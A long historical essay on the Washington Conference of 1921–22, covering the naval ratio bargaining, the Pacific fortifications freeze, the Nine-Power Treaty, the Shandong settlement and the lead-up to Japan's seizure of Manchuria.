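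The gap is wider in a simple model of a gunnery battle, because the larger fleet fires more shells and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. Fighting power in this model grows with the square of the number of ships, so the American advantage would be about 2.0 to 1 with Japan at 70 per cent and 2.8 to 1 with Japan at 60 per cent.

### The talks of 1 and 2 December

In 1936 Eugene Dooman, a State Department official, read extracts from the unpublished minutes of these talks to American officials who were considering a British proposal to renew the fortifications freeze. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records what Dooman read.

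Katō approached Balfour first, in a private conversation on 1 December. He suggested that the powers stop fortifying their Pacific islands and offered to leave Formosa, the Pescadores and Oshima (Amami-Oshima, south of Japan's main islands) as they were.

That day, Hughes thought the American people would probably refuse to "fetter themselves" over their own possessions, and he distinguished between a naval base, which another country might regard as offensive, and fortifications meant only for defence. He then outlined an idea he had not yet put to his colleagues or to Harding. If either the United States or Japan wanted to build fortifications in the Pacific, it would notify the other, which could then terminate the whole naval agreement. If the American public insisted on fortifying Guam, for example, Japan would be free to build ships.

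Hughes's idea would have linked bases to tonnage in the treaty. Each country could have fortified its islands, knowing that doing so could release the other from the naval limits, and the other could have responded without having to prove a violation. But this would have made the limits fragile, because a single vote in Congress to fortify Guam could have released Japan from them. Hughes dropped the idea, and the final treaty prohibited new fortifications without giving any country a special right to withdraw over them.

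Katō, Hughes and Balfour met on 2 December. Katō said Tokyo had worked out the 10:10:7 ratio some time before and that the government and parliament supported it. He still believed Japan was entitled to 70 per cent but did not want to argue the technical case because he thought it would be fruitless. He wanted to know how he could justify 60 per cent to the Japanese public. The *Mutsu* made this harder because it had steamed 500 miles under its own power and had gone into commission two days earlier. Katō warned that if he could not satisfy people at home, the concession would "rankle" and damage the good feeling that a real settlement required.

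He asked the others how they might help, and made two suggestions himself. The proposed four-power agreement would be "of great assistance", he said, and so would a freeze on fortifications, because news of American works in the Pacific islands always caused alarm in Japan. He asked the United States not to add to its fortifications or naval bases at Guam, in the Philippines or in Hawaii. Even with that promise, he said, he would have considerable difficulty accepting 60 per cent.

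Hughes answered that he could consider the freeze only as part of an agreement in which Japan also accepted the four-power treaty and the American naval proposal. He wanted all the parties to the four-power treaty to accept the same restriction, and he warned that the United States could not keep making concessions after everything it had already offered to scrap. Balfour supported the freeze, which would restrict Britain little as long as it could build its planned base at Singapore. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so Hughes could judge how much the Japanese government would let Katō concede.

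Dooman concluded in 1936 that the United States had agreed to the freeze "largely by way of concession to Japan". He had a reason to stress this, since he opposed renewing the freeze unless Japan gave something in return. But the minutes support his conclusion. They show that Katō asked for the freeze and that Hughes was reluctant until he could exchange it for the ratio.

### Tokyo's acceptance

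Newspapers reported a deal almost immediately. *Smaller Navies*, an Australian press dispatch in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, reported that Japan had provisionally accepted the ratio on 2 December, subject to a satisfactory arrangement on fortifications. A dispatch from Tokyo the next day, also in Papers Past, reported that the government had told Katō to accept and to seek a reduction in American fortifications in Hawaii and the Philippines, which was more than he had asked for. Both reports were probably premature, because Hughes told Jusserand on 5 December that he was still waiting to hear Japan's position.

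*The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram from the American embassy, gives a better account. Warren was answering a telegram Hughes had sent on 3 December, and he reported a full discussion with Uchida Kōsai, the foreign minister. Uchida was willing to yield on the ratio "as a part of the general agreement" on Pacific and Far Eastern questions, including fortifications. This matched the condition Hughes had set in Washington.

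Warren also learned what Uchida had told the Privy Council, which advised the emperor on treaties, at a special session that morning. Uchida said Japan intended to join the agreement because the United States, Britain and France would necessarily stand together, and Japan must not be isolated. The government had taken the ratio out of the naval experts' hands and left the delegation to settle it as part of the larger question. He did not discuss 60 or 70 per cent, and the councillors understood that Japan would not insist on 70. They were satisfied with the talks' progress but asked for another report when the agreements were more definite.

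The telegram is good evidence of a link between the ratio and the political agreements, because Uchida was defending the policy to Japanese officials as well as bargaining with Americans. It also suggests that the freeze was only part of the reason Japan accepted the ratio. Warren mentions that Uchida reported on fortifications, but he gives the most detail on Uchida's argument about the danger of isolation, which the Four-Power Treaty addressed.

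A mid-December press report in Papers Past called Japan's acceptance "unconditional", apart from an earnest plea for the *Mutsu*. This is hard to reconcile with what Uchida told Warren. But the four governments had agreed on the text of the Pacific treaty on 9 December, and Hughes had already said he might accept a freeze, so Katō had fewer conditions left to press.

Katō also had little chance of getting a better ratio by refusing. He had already admitted that Japan could not complete its eight-eight plan, and if Hughes's calculation was right, Japan's fleet before any agreement was closer to half the size of the American fleet. The freeze probably did more to help him defend 60 per cent at home than to change his own mind. Uchida's decision to bypass the naval experts made agreement easier, but it meant that many of the officers who had demanded 70 per cent never accepted the reasons for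 giving it up.

### The price of the *Mutsu*

Hughes sympathised with Katō's plea for the *Mutsu*. Balfour agreed that Japan could keep the ship if the ratio did not change and Japan scrapped older tonnage to compensate, according to the same press report.

This dealt with the ships' tonnage but not their quality. The *Mutsu* was one of the few battleships whose design took account of the Battle of Jutland. Hughes's opening plan would have left each of the three navies with one such ship: the American *Maryland*, the British *Hood* and the Japanese *Nagato*. If Japan kept the *Mutsu*, it would have two. In the official statement of 15 December, which Papers Past's *Smaller Navies* reproduces, Hughes acknowledged that the difference in tonnage was small but said the difference in efficiency was considerable.

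On 13 December he proposed that the United States finish the *Colorado* and the *Washington*, which the official statement describes as about 90 per cent complete. Balfour protested that Britain had no comparable ships to finish, according to the naval-history site Navy General Board. The treaty therefore allowed Britain two new ships. The American navy later completed the *West Virginia* in place of the *Washington*.

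In return for their new ships, the United States would scrap the *North Dakota* and *Delaware*, and Britain would scrap four older ships.

Japan did better than 60 per cent in its newest ships, since it would have two post-Jutland ships against three each for Britain and the United States, or 67 per cent. But the ratio of its total tonnage to that of the United States fell to about 57 per cent. *Foreign Relations of the United States* lists 301,320 tons for Japan and 525,850 for the United States once the two American ships were finished. Katō could tell the Japanese public that he had saved the *Mutsu*, and Hughes could tell the Senate that he had protected the ratio.

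The three governments announced the ratio, the exchange over the *Mutsu* and the fortifications freeze together on 15 December.

### Bases and distance

The 60 and 70 per cent ratios compared the sizes of the two fleets, but in a war over the Philippines or China the American fleet would first have to cross the Pacific. Guam is about 3,300 nautical miles from Hawaii, and Manila is about 1,500 miles farther west.

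A fleet loses strength on such a voyage. Fouled hulls slow the ships, machinery wears out, and some ships have to stay behind to guard the tankers and supply vessels. The losses are much worse after a battle. If neither Guam nor Manila had a dock large enough for a battleship, a damaged American ship would have to return to Hawaii for repairs and might sink or meet submarines on the way. A damaged Japanese ship could reach a home dockyard in a few days and might return to the fighting.

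American naval planners used a rule of thumb that a fleet lost about a tenth of its fighting strength for every thousand miles it went from its base. Applied to the two ratios, the rule gives the following American strength as a multiple of Japan's:

| Position of the American fleet, with no working base west of Hawaii | Japan at 60 per cent | Japan at 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 1.67 | 1.43 |
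| Guam | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Manila | 0.87 | 0.74 |

These figures are rough and leave out any strength the Japanese fleet would lose on its own shorter voyage, but they show why Katō could give way on the ratio. With Japan at 60 per cent, the American fleet would fall below the one-and-a-half-to-one margin after a thousand miles, less than a third of the way to Guam. To reach Guam with that margin, it would have to leave Hawaii with more than twice Japan's strength.

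The extra tenth that Japan wanted would have cut the American advantage by about 14 per cent. By the same rule, 1,400 miles of ocean would have reduced it by the same amount. A first-class American base at Guam would have cancelled the effect of 3,300 miles, so preventing that base helped Japan more than another ship and a half would have.

### What Article XIX covered

Article XIX required the United States, the British Empire and Japan to keep fortifications and naval bases in listed territories as they were when the treaty was signed. France did not take part, although Hughes had asked on 2 December that all parties to the four-power agreement accept the restriction.

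| Power | Territories under the freeze | Territories outside it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Philippines, Guam, the Aleutians and its other Pacific island possessions, including any acquired later | Hawaii; islands next to the coasts of the United States, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone, except the Aleutians |
| British Empire | Hong Kong; Pacific island possessions east of longitude 110° east, including any acquired later | Singapore; islands next to Canada; Australia and its territories; New Zealand |
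| Japan | The Kuriles, the Bonins, Amami-Oshima, the Ryukyus, Formosa and the Pescadores; any Pacific islands acquired later | Japan's main islands |

The article does not mention Singapore, which was outside the freeze because it lies at about 104° east, six degrees west of the line. Britain could therefore build a main fleet base there while leaving Hong Kong's fortifications as they were. The United States could still fortify Hawaii, which Katō had asked to include in the freeze. Japan's list also omits the former German islands it held under mandate, but the League's mandate terms separately prohibited bases and fortifications there.

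In the listed territories, a government could not build new bases or fortifications, strengthen coast defences, or expand existing facilities for repairing and maintaining naval forces. The restriction on repair facilities mattered most to a fleet operating far from home. Under it, the United States could keep using its small yards in the Philippines but could not enlarge them to serve a battle fleet.

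Governments could still make repairs and replace "worn-out weapons and equipment" as was customary in peacetime. The article did not specify how much better a replacement gun could be. It also contained no inventory of existing works and no right of inspection, so each government had to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the others were complying.

The December announcement had exempted "Japan proper" without settling which islands that included. In January Balfour tried to define the area of the freeze with lines on a map of the western Pacific. The Japanese government objected because the lines enclosed the Bonins and Amami-Oshima, which it regarded as part of Japan proper. This was awkward for Katō, who had told Balfour on 1 December that Japan was willing to leave Oshima unfortified.

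The negotiators settled the dispute by naming Japan's islands individually. Japan's reply reached Washington by 30 January, and Papers Past's *Arms Conference* reported that it generally approved the plan agreed by Hughes, Balfour and Katō. The list printed that day included the Bonins and Oshima, and the final treaty added the Kuriles. Tokyo gave way on including the islands, but it avoided a boundary that appeared to treat part of Japan as a colonial zone. It had made the same complaint about the Four-Power Treaty.

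### Did the United States give up the western Pacific?

American naval officers complained that Hughes had conceded too much. The United States had given up both the chance to build the world's largest fleet and the bases that even a smaller fleet would need to fight near Asia. They believed this left Japan in control of the western Pacific. The Philippines might fall before help arrived, and the American fleet might arrive too weak to recover them.

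The usual reply is that Congress would never have paid for the bases. Several officials in Pell's record thought so little of the sites that they saw no point in fortifying them even after the treaty ended. Admiral William Standley, the head of the navy, pointed out that the United States had held the Philippines for thirty-eight years without fortifying them. Article XIX could have prevented fortification for at most the last fourteen of those years, and no naval treaty prevented it during the first twenty-four. General Stanley Embick called the islands "indefensible" and described Corregidor, the fortified island at the entrance to Manila Bay, as a refuge where the flag might be kept flying.

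Officials speaking in 1936 may have underestimated what the United States could have built if it had started in 1922. But in 1939, after the freeze had expired, the House of Representatives refused to pay even for harbour improvements at Guam. Congress seems very unlikely to have paid for a fortress there in the early 1920s, when it wanted to cut naval spending.

In return for its promise, the United States also received a commitment under Article XIX that Japan would not build a large base on Formosa. The island lies just north of the Philippines, and a base there would have threatened Manila more directly than one in Japan itself. Japan had less need of such a base, however, because its home dockyards were much closer to the Philippines than Hawaii was.

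The critics had a stronger argument about bargaining power. Katō had told Hughes that each report of new American fortifications alarmed the Japanese public, so the possibility of a base at Guam gave the United States some leverage even if Congress was unlikely to fund it. Hughes used that leverage to obtain the ratio but could not use it again while the treaty lasted. He made a good trade if the alternative was an unfortified Guam and no agreement on ships, which seems most likely.

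The trade left the United States with little means of forcing Japan to respect American interests on the Asian mainland. Norman Davis, who led the 1936 discussion, said that at Washington his country had surrendered its superiority in the Pacific in return for "a pledge of political stability". In China, where Japan had the most to gain by breaking such a pledge, the Americans relied on the Nine-Power Treaty.

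## The Nine-Power Treaty, Shandong and the Open Door in China

China was the most likely cause of a war between Japan and the United States, since neither claimed the other's territory. Japan wanted priority in China, while the United States wanted equal access. Japan had planned its fleet with this dispute in mind, and American planners had to assume that defending the Open Door might mean crossing the Pacific. The Four-Power Treaty covered only islands, so it did not settle the dispute. Without an agreement on China, the naval limits would have left both governments with smaller fleets and the same reason to enlarge them once the limits ended.

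Willoughby (1922) writes in *China at the Conference* that all the conference's work on political questions concerned China, except for part of one session on Siberia. Westel Willoughby was an American political scientist who served as technical expert to the Chinese delegation. He does not count the Four-Power Treaty, which the delegates negotiated in private.

Japan had already endorsed the Open Door many times, including in the alliance treaty of 1902, so another endorsement would settle little. In October 1921 the Foreign Office warned the British delegates that it would be "practically impossible to convict Japan" of breaking the rules John Hay had proposed in 1899. Those rules dealt with tariffs, shipping and railway freight, but Japan was expanding through loans, mines, railways and banks. No single measure clearly broke the rules, but together they kept other countries' businesses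 out of whole regions. Foreign merchants in China joked that the door was open only to the Japanese. The conference therefore needed a broader definition of the Open Door, and needed Japan to accept it.

### Ten points and four principles

China's delegates wanted more than equal treatment for foreign traders. On 16 November Alfred Sze, the Chinese minister in Washington, presented ten points to the committee on the Far East. He asked the powers to respect China's territory and independence and to lift the limits on its political, judicial and administrative freedom. He also asked them to declare every special right they claimed in China, so that the conference could examine its validity. Any right they failed to declare would lapse. In return, China would apply equal opportunity throughout the republic and promise never to lease territory again.

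Sze represented a government in Beijing that controlled only part of the country, and regional armies ruled much of the rest. The French premier, Aristide Briand, asked the committee, "What is China?" But the other delegations could not ignore Sze, because the Chinese had refused to sign the Versailles Treaty in protest over Shandong and might walk out again. Sze privately told John Jordan, a former British minister in Beijing, that he had written the broad language largely for the Chinese public and that China could be flexible.

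Elihu Root offered to reduce the common ground to a short statement. On 21 November he presented four principles, which the delegates later adopted, with small changes, as Article I of the Nine-Power Treaty. In it the other eight governments promise:

1. to respect China's sovereignty, its independence and its "territorial and administrative integrity";
2. to give China the fullest opportunity to develop and maintain an effective and stable government;
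3. to use their influence to establish and maintain equal opportunity for the commerce and industry of all nations throughout China;
4. not to exploit China's troubles to gain special rights at the expense of other friendly countries' citizens, and not to countenance action "inimical to the security" of those countries.

Root told the committee that his text contained nothing new and that he was not proposing a treaty. He had written it quickly, without the State Department's advisers, to help the delegates begin discussing the practical questions. The delegates did not put the principles into a treaty until the last week of the conference, and the Dutch delegation had to cable The Hague for permission to accept them as binding. The principles, which summarized old declarations, became the main legal promise to China, although nobody had defined their terms.

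Root did explain one limit when Katō Tomosaburō asked whether "administrative integrity" affected privileges that China had already granted to foreign countries. He replied that it did not affect valid grants, since a sovereign state can make treaties that restrict itself, and respecting its sovereignty means respecting those treaties. By this reasoning, foreign courts on Chinese soil and a tariff fixed by treaty were consistent with China's independence. Wellington Koo, China's other leading delegate, asked whether the principle would perpetuate existing conditions. Hughes assured him that the committee could still discuss removing particular restrictions.

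### The rules on concessions and railways

Article II bars the nine parties from making any agreement, with one another or with an outside power, that would impair the principles in Article I. Auckland Geddes proposed it on 8 December, after Koo had complained that foreign governments recognised one another's spheres of influence in China without consulting the Chinese. Hanihara Masanao, a Japanese delegate, pointed out that under Geddes's wording China could still cede territory to a country outside the conference. Hughes therefore made the promise binding on China as well. Koo did not get the stronger provision he had asked for, which would have given China the right to take part in any agreement that affected it.

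Article III extends the Open Door from trade to industry. A company with the sole right to mine coal or build railways in a province can exclude competitors even if everyone pays the same tariff. The eight powers agreed not to seek, or help their citizens seek, "any general superiority of rights" over economic development in any particular region. They also renounced monopolies that would exclude other countries' businesses or, through their "scope, duration or geographical extent", defeat equal opportunity in practice. The article still allows a company to acquire the rights it needs for a particular undertaking, since few investors would finance a mine that a rival could also work. China agreed to follow the same principles when it granted concessions.

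Root proposed Article IV because private businesses could also create spheres of influence. In 1898 British and German banks had divided parts of China between them, and he feared that bankers might again commit their governments. The parties therefore promised not to support agreements among their citizens to create such spheres. Article V prohibited unfair discrimination on Chinese railways, including foreign-controlled ones. British traders had complained that Japanese-run lines found indirect ways to favour Japanese goods. Article VI protected China's rights as a neutral in other countries' wars. The Chinese insisted on it because Japanese troops had marched through Chinese territory outside the German leasehold to capture the leasehold in 1914.

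### The Board of Reference

Someone had to decide when a concession was large enough to break Article III. In November, Hubert Llewellyn Smith, the British government's chief economic adviser, had looked for a rule based on a concession's area, duration and scope, and concluded that no fixed limit would work. If all of a region's deposits of a mineral lay in one district, for example, even a small concession could create a monopoly. He suggested that any party to the agreement should be able to challenge a concession before an international tribunal independent of the Chinese authorities.

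Smith had American businesses in mind as well as Japanese ones. He cited a 1914 agreement that gave Standard Oil petroleum rights in two provinces for sixty years, and called it an "outrageous monopoly".

Geddes put a milder version of the idea to the committee on 16 January 1922. Overnight and the next morning, the British redrafted Hughes's Open Door resolution to include a Board of Reference. Smith prepared the text in consultation with John MacMurray of the State Department, and Hughes presented it as his own. This explains why the historian Hattori credits Hughes with the board, although the idea was British.

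The delegates weakened the board in three steps. Smith's tribunal might have issued binding decisions, but under the draft of 17 January the board could only investigate and report. Hughes told the committee that the board's findings would "bind no one".

The board then lost its authority over existing concessions. The draft would have let parties submit an old concession that conflicted with another one or with the new principles. Albert Sarraut of France worried that governments would use the board to attack one another's existing rights. Shidehara Kijūrō argued on 18 January that the resolution gave the Open Door a new definition, which should not apply to the past, and proposed limiting the board to future concessions. Hughes replied by reading twenty years of Open Door declarations into the record to show that the definition was old. Robert Borden of Canada, a member of the British Empire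 delegation, then suggested dropping the whole clause, since the parties to a dispute could still submit an old concession by mutual consent. Hughes agreed in order to keep the support of Japan and France.

Hughes finally took the board out of the treaty. On 30 January he told Balfour that it was the item most likely to cause trouble in the Senate. The conference put it in a separate resolution and left its membership and procedure to a later conference on Chinese tariffs. The governments never set up the board.

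The second change did the most to protect Japan, whose strength in Manchuria came from leases, railways and treaty rights it already held. A board that examined these might have embarrassed Tokyo even if it could only publish reports. Hattori argues that Japan could join the new order because the board would not question its existing position, and Shidehara's objections make this convincing. Japan would probably not have signed if Hughes had insisted on a stronger board.

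### A promise without enforcement

Without the board, Article VII provided the treaty's only procedure for disputes. It required "full and frank communication" among the parties concerned whenever any party believed that a situation involved the treaty and that discussion was desirable. Hughes made clear that Article VII, unlike the Four-Power Treaty, did not require a joint conference, so the parties could satisfy it by exchanging diplomatic notes.

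The treaty provided no court to identify violations and no penalty for them. None of the eight powers had to defend China or help it defend itself. In Article I each promised to respect China's territory, which meant only that the power making the promise would not violate it. The third principle required the powers to "use their influence", but only for equal commercial opportunity. Balfour had told Lloyd George in November that the powers would be "collectively responsible for preventing" violations of Root's principles, but the final text gave them no such duty.

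Unlike the Four-Power Treaty and the naval treaty, the Nine-Power Treaty had no procedure for withdrawal, and its promises to China continued indefinitely. A government that regretted them would therefore have to break them openly or argue that they did not apply to what it was doing.

### Japan leaves Shandong

American senators saw Shandong as a better test of Japan's intentions than any general promise. Lodge and Root had warned Balfour that the Senate would reject the Four-Power Treaty unless Japan returned the territory. Japan would discuss the issue only with China, while China wanted the whole conference to consider it. As a compromise, the two delegations met outside the conference from 1 December, with British and American observers present.

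The Chinese and Japanese delegates settled most of the smaller questions fairly quickly but could not agree on the railway from the port of Qingdao to Jinan, the provincial capital. Japan first asked for a joint company to run the line. It later asked China to buy the railway with a Japanese loan and keep Japanese officials in senior posts until it had repaid the loan. China wanted to pay at once, so that Japan would have no reason to keep managing the line. Chinese students in Washington opposed any concession and delayed the first meeting by preventing some of the Chinese delegates from leaving their residence.

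The talks broke down on 20 December. A week later Miles Lampson, one of the British observers, warned a Japanese delegate that failure would be disastrous for the Four-Power Treaty in the Senate. In early January Balfour told Katō that Shandong and the Pacific treaty seemed "as far as the Poles asunder" but were closely connected. The warnings had some effect, and Japan dropped its demand for joint management but still insisted on a Japanese traffic manager.

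Hughes and Balfour had avoided formal mediation because they did not want to appear to impose a settlement, but on 18 January they decided to step in informally. Balfour would try to persuade the Japanese, because Britain was their ally, and Hughes would try to persuade the Chinese, who regarded the United States as a friend. On 21 January Shidehara went beyond his instructions from Tokyo and accepted Maurice Hankey's suggested compromise on the traffic manager.

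Hughes was blunter with the Chinese, telling them on 22 January that if they refused, there would be no more conferences on Shandong and no more American diplomatic support on it. The American and British ministers in Beijing warned the Chinese government that it would also lose the customs and Open Door agreements. President Harding repeated the message to Sze in person, at China's request, and the Chinese accepted on 31 January. Until then, Hughes had held back the final versions of the other two China treaties, which the powers used to press China into an agreement with Japan even though one of them promised respect for China's independence.

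China and Japan signed the Shandong Treaty on 4 February. Japan agreed to return the Jiaozhou leasehold within six months of the treaty's taking effect, withdraw its troops, and give up Germany's old preferential rights in the province. The customs house at Qingdao would become a full part of the Chinese service. A joint company would run the mines, and its Japanese capital could not exceed its Chinese capital.

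China had to buy the railway for 53,406,141 gold marks, the assessed value of what the Germans had left behind, plus the cost of Japanese improvements less depreciation. It would pay in fifteen-year treasury notes, which it could redeem after five years. Until it redeemed them, it had to employ a Japanese traffic manager, and a Japanese chief accountant who shared authority with a Chinese one, all under a Chinese managing director. China could appoint a Chinese assistant traffic manager after two and a half years.

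This was a real concession by Japan, because its troops were already in the province and China could not have forced them out. Japan handed over the leasehold in December 1922 and the railway in January 1923. But China was paying Japan for a railway on Chinese soil that Japan had captured from Germany, which is one reason Koo and Sze found the terms hard to defend at home.

On 17 November Balfour asked London for permission to offer back Weihaiwei, a port on the Shandong peninsula that Britain had leased since 1898. Curzon objected that Britain would "get nothing in return". Balfour, who had already told his delegation that China had only promises to give, replied that there was no better use for Weihaiwei than easing the Shandong talks. Britain would also look hypocritical if it stayed after urging Japan to leave. He announced the return on 1 February, going beyond Curzon's instructions,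 but Britain did not hand over the port until 1930.

Balfour refused to discuss returning Kowloon, arguing that Hong Kong needed it for its defence. France offered to give up its leasehold at Guangzhouwan if the other powers gave up theirs, but they did not, and France kept Guangzhouwan until 1945.

### Two readings of Manchuria

Japan would not apply the Shandong settlement to Manchuria, the north-eastern region of China where it had far larger interests. When the committee discussed leased territories on 3 December, Hanihara said that Japan could not give up Port Arthur and Dalian in the near future. He argued that Manchuria was so close to Japan that it affected Japan's economy and security. He also reminded the Americans, British and French that they had promised to safeguard these interests in 1920, when their banks and Japan's formed a consortium to lend to China.

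A Japanese official could find support for this position in the new treaty. In its fourth principle, the parties agreed not to countenance action "inimical to the security" of friendly states. The wording resembled the assurances of 1920, and Japan was the friendly state most likely to say that events in Manchuria threatened its security. When Root presented the text, Balfour asked what "security" meant. Hughes's explanation satisfied him, but the minutes do not record it.

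In the Lansing-Ishii Agreement of 1917, the United States recognised that Japan had "special interests" in China, particularly in the parts next to Japanese territory. In a secret protocol, the two governments also promised not to exploit wartime conditions to seek special rights in China at the expense of other friendly states. The historian Sadao Asada argues that Root borrowed language from this agreement to signal that the United States still accepted Japan's special interests. The historian Thomas Buckley finds too little evidence for this in the archives.

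Hughes described the borrowing to Henry Stimson, then secretary of state, on 4 April 1932. A footnote in an American printing of the treaty, *Treaty between the United States of America, Belgium, the British Empire, China* (1922), quotes Stimson's record of the conversation. Hughes said that he had produced Japan's secret promise and that it went into Root's draft "without saying anything to anybody". In this account, the borrowed words turned a private Japanese promise into a public obligation and gave Japan no new recognition.

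Hughes was speaking ten years later, during the Manchurian crisis, when an American statesman had good reason to prefer this interpretation. His explanation is still plausible, because the words about special rights closely match the secret protocol. But it does not explain the other half of the fourth principle, the security clause, where Asada's argument about Japanese expectations is harder to dismiss.

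The Americans read the treaty as ruling out special interests in the old sense. Manchuria belonged to China, and Article I made no exception for it. Root had first suggested distinguishing "China proper" from the outlying territories, but Koo refused to discuss his country's boundaries and the delegates wrote "China". Article III also prohibited governments from seeking a general superiority of economic rights in any region, and Japan wanted something close to that in Manchuria. Harding told the Senate in March 1922 that the Lansing-Ishii Agreement had no force where it conflicted with the new treaty, and the United States and Japan cancelled the agreement in April 1923.

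The Americans had the better argument about new claims, since the treaty contained no exception that would let Japan demand further privileges in Manchuria. Japan's case was stronger for rights it already held, because Root had said that valid grants would stand and the delegates had worded Article III to apply only to the future. Much therefore depended on whether those rights were valid, and many of them came from the treaties that China had signed on 25 May 1915 under an ultimatum.

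Japan had taken over Russia's lease on Port Arthur and Dalian, which was due to expire in 1923. The 1915 treaties extended the lease to ninety-nine years. If those treaties were void, Japan would soon lose its legal claim to its main base in Manchuria.

On 14 December, as the naval powers were completing their agreement on the ratio, China pressed for a debate on the Twenty-One Demands. Hughes suspended the committee, saying the naval talks should come first, and it did not return to the Open Door until 16 January. At the end of the conference, Shidehara refused to cancel the 1915 treaties. He argued that no treaty would be safe if a government could revoke it by claiming it had signed unwillingly. He offered three smaller concessions. Japan would open its options on certain railway and tax-backed loans in southern Manchuria and eastern Inner Mongolia to the international consortium, stop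 insisting on preference for Japanese advisers in southern Manchuria, and formally abandon the last group of demands.

The Chinese delegation answered that Japan had given nothing in return for the treaties, and that they violated other countries' rights and the principles the conference had just adopted. Hughes repeated the reservation the United States had made in 1915. The conference recorded the statements and left the treaties in force.

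Willoughby explains that the Chinese took such care over statements that changed nothing at the time because they did not want anyone to argue later that China had silently accepted the limits on its sovereignty. The statements preserved China's legal claim but left Japan free to act on the 1915 treaties while China denied that they were binding.

### What China had to wait for

China signed the Nine-Power Treaty as an equal, but foreign governments still controlled its tariff. Nineteenth-century treaties limited import duties to 5 per cent of a product's value. The official price lists were out of date, so China collected less than that, between 3.5 and 4 per cent by Borden's estimate. Most of that money went to repay foreign loans.

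On 23 November Koo asked for a tariff rate of 12.5 per cent from the start of 1922 and for a date when China would regain full control of its tariff. Britain had agreed to 12.5 per cent in a treaty of 1902, on condition that China abolish *likin*, the local taxes on goods moving through the country. The government in Beijing was too weak to do this, and Llewellyn Smith admitted privately that insisting on the condition amounted to a "Tariff Blockade". He still opposed giving China control, because he expected corrupt officials to set rates to benefit favoured businesses.

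Borden proposed 7.5 per cent as an interim rate. Japan feared that higher duties would hurt its exports and wanted China to use the extra revenue to repay foreign debts, many of them to Japanese lenders. British merchants in Shanghai objected too, and Curzon told his delegates to offer no more than 6.25 per cent. Borden broke the deadlock by leaving the hardest questions to a special conference in China.

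The nine governments put this compromise in a separate agreement, the *Treaty Between the Nine Powers Conserning the Chinese Customs Tariff* (1922, "The World and Japan" Database). Officials would first revise the price lists so that China collected a true 5 per cent. The special conference would then meet within three months of the treaty's taking effect and authorise a surtax of 2.5 per cent, or up to 5 per cent on luxuries. It could decide when the surtax began and how China spent the money. On imports worth $100, China was collecting about $4. It could expect $5 after the revision and $7.50 with the 2.5 per cent surtax, compared with the $12.50 Koo had asked for.

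The powers also put off the question of foreign courts. Under extraterritoriality, many foreigners in China answered to their own consuls instead of Chinese judges. Britain, the United States and Japan had promised in 1902 and 1903 to give up this privilege once China reformed its legal system. At Washington the powers agreed only to send a commission to study Chinese justice.

| China's request | Result at Washington |
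|---|---|
| Control of its own tariff | A true 5 per cent duty, a later surtax, and no date for full control |
| An end to foreign courts | A commission of inquiry |
| A review of all special rights | No compulsory review of existing concessions |
| A part in any agreement affecting China | A ban on agreements contrary to Article I |
| Respect for its neutrality | Article VI |
| Removal of foreign post offices | A resolution to abolish them |

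Koo accepted the customs agreement but told the committee that China would raise the issue of tariff control again. The powers had a reasonable case for delay, since Beijing could not enforce reforms in provinces it did not govern. But the low tariff deprived the Beijing government of money it needed to restore its authority.

### Russia's absence and the wait until 1925

Soviet Russia did not attend the conference, although it bordered Manchuria and had a claim to the Chinese Eastern Railway, which crossed the north of the region. The delegates passed resolutions about the railway without Soviet participation. Under Article VIII, other countries could join the Nine-Power Treaty only if the signatories recognised their governments, and in 1922 none had formally recognised the Soviet government. Japan therefore accepted limits in Manchuria that did not bind its main rival there.

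Balfour worried that China might lease territory to the Soviets, and Hughes proposed an article to prevent it. Koo said China had no intention of leasing more land, but he refused to accept another treaty restriction on its sovereignty and offered a separate pledge instead.

The treaty could not take effect until all nine governments had ratified it. The US Senate consented on 30 March 1922 and the US president ratified it on 9 June 1923, according to "The World and Japan" Database. France delayed ratification much longer because of a dispute over China's indemnity for the Boxer Uprising of 1900. France wanted payment in gold francs, while China wanted to pay in paper francs, which had lost much of their value since the war. The two governments settled this in April 1925, and the last ratifications reached Washington on 5 August.

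Because of the delay, the special conference on Chinese tariffs did not open in Beijing until October 1925, more than three and a half years after the delegates had promised China a surtax.

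## Japan's seizure of Manchuria, 1931 to 1933

The tariff conference opened in Beijing on 26 October 1925 and broke up the following summer without authorising the surtax. In November the foreign delegates had agreed that China should control its own tariff from 1 January 1929, and the Chinese had promised to abolish *likin* by then. But the delegates could not agree on the rates for the years in between, or on how much of the revenue should go to foreign creditors. In April 1926 a civil war brought down the host government, leaving the foreign delegates with nobody to negotiate with.

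### The treaties by 1931

The Nationalist Party, whose army marched north from Guangzhou in July 1926, promised to abolish the "unequal treaties" and did not intend to wait for the foreign powers to act. "Unequal treaties" was its name for the agreements that fixed China's tariff and exempted foreigners from Chinese courts. In January 1927 Chinese crowds occupied the British concession at Hankou, a district that Britain ran, and Britain gave it up the next month. In March Nationalist troops attacked foreigners in Nanjing, and British and American warships shelled the city. The Nationalists took Beijing in June 1928. A month later their government announced that it would end the treaties that had expired and renegotiate the rest.

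The powers had expected at Washington to deal with China together, but they now dealt with it separately. Britain proposed in December 1926 that they grant the surtax without conditions. On 25 July 1928 the United States signed a separate treaty accepting China's control of its own tariff. Britain followed in December, while Japan held out until May 1930.

Japan also acted alone, sending soldiers back to Shandong in 1927 and again in 1928, when they fought the Nationalists at Jinan. In June 1928 officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force that guarded the Port Arthur leasehold and the South Manchuria Railway, murdered Zhang Zuolin, the Chinese general who ruled Manchuria. His son Zhang Xueliang took over and joined the Nationalists that December. Chinese railways in the region began to compete with the Japanese line.

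In 1929 Zhang tried to seize the Chinese Eastern Railway from its Soviet managers, and Soviet troops defeated him. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, appealed without effect to both sides under the Pact of Paris, a 1928 treaty renouncing war as an instrument of policy. Newman (1980), in *Henry L. Stimson and the Japanese Dilemma, 1931-1932*, suggests that the dispute may have encouraged the Japanese army in its plans for Manchuria.

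### MacMurray's memorandum

John MacMurray, who had helped to draft the Board of Reference at Washington, was American minister to China from 1925 to 1929. In 1935 the State Department asked him to assess the Far Eastern crisis, and his memorandum of 1 November blamed much of it on China and the United States. According to the Japan Times' summary in *Old memo presages present struggles* (2000), he denied that Japan had been an "unprovoked aggressor".

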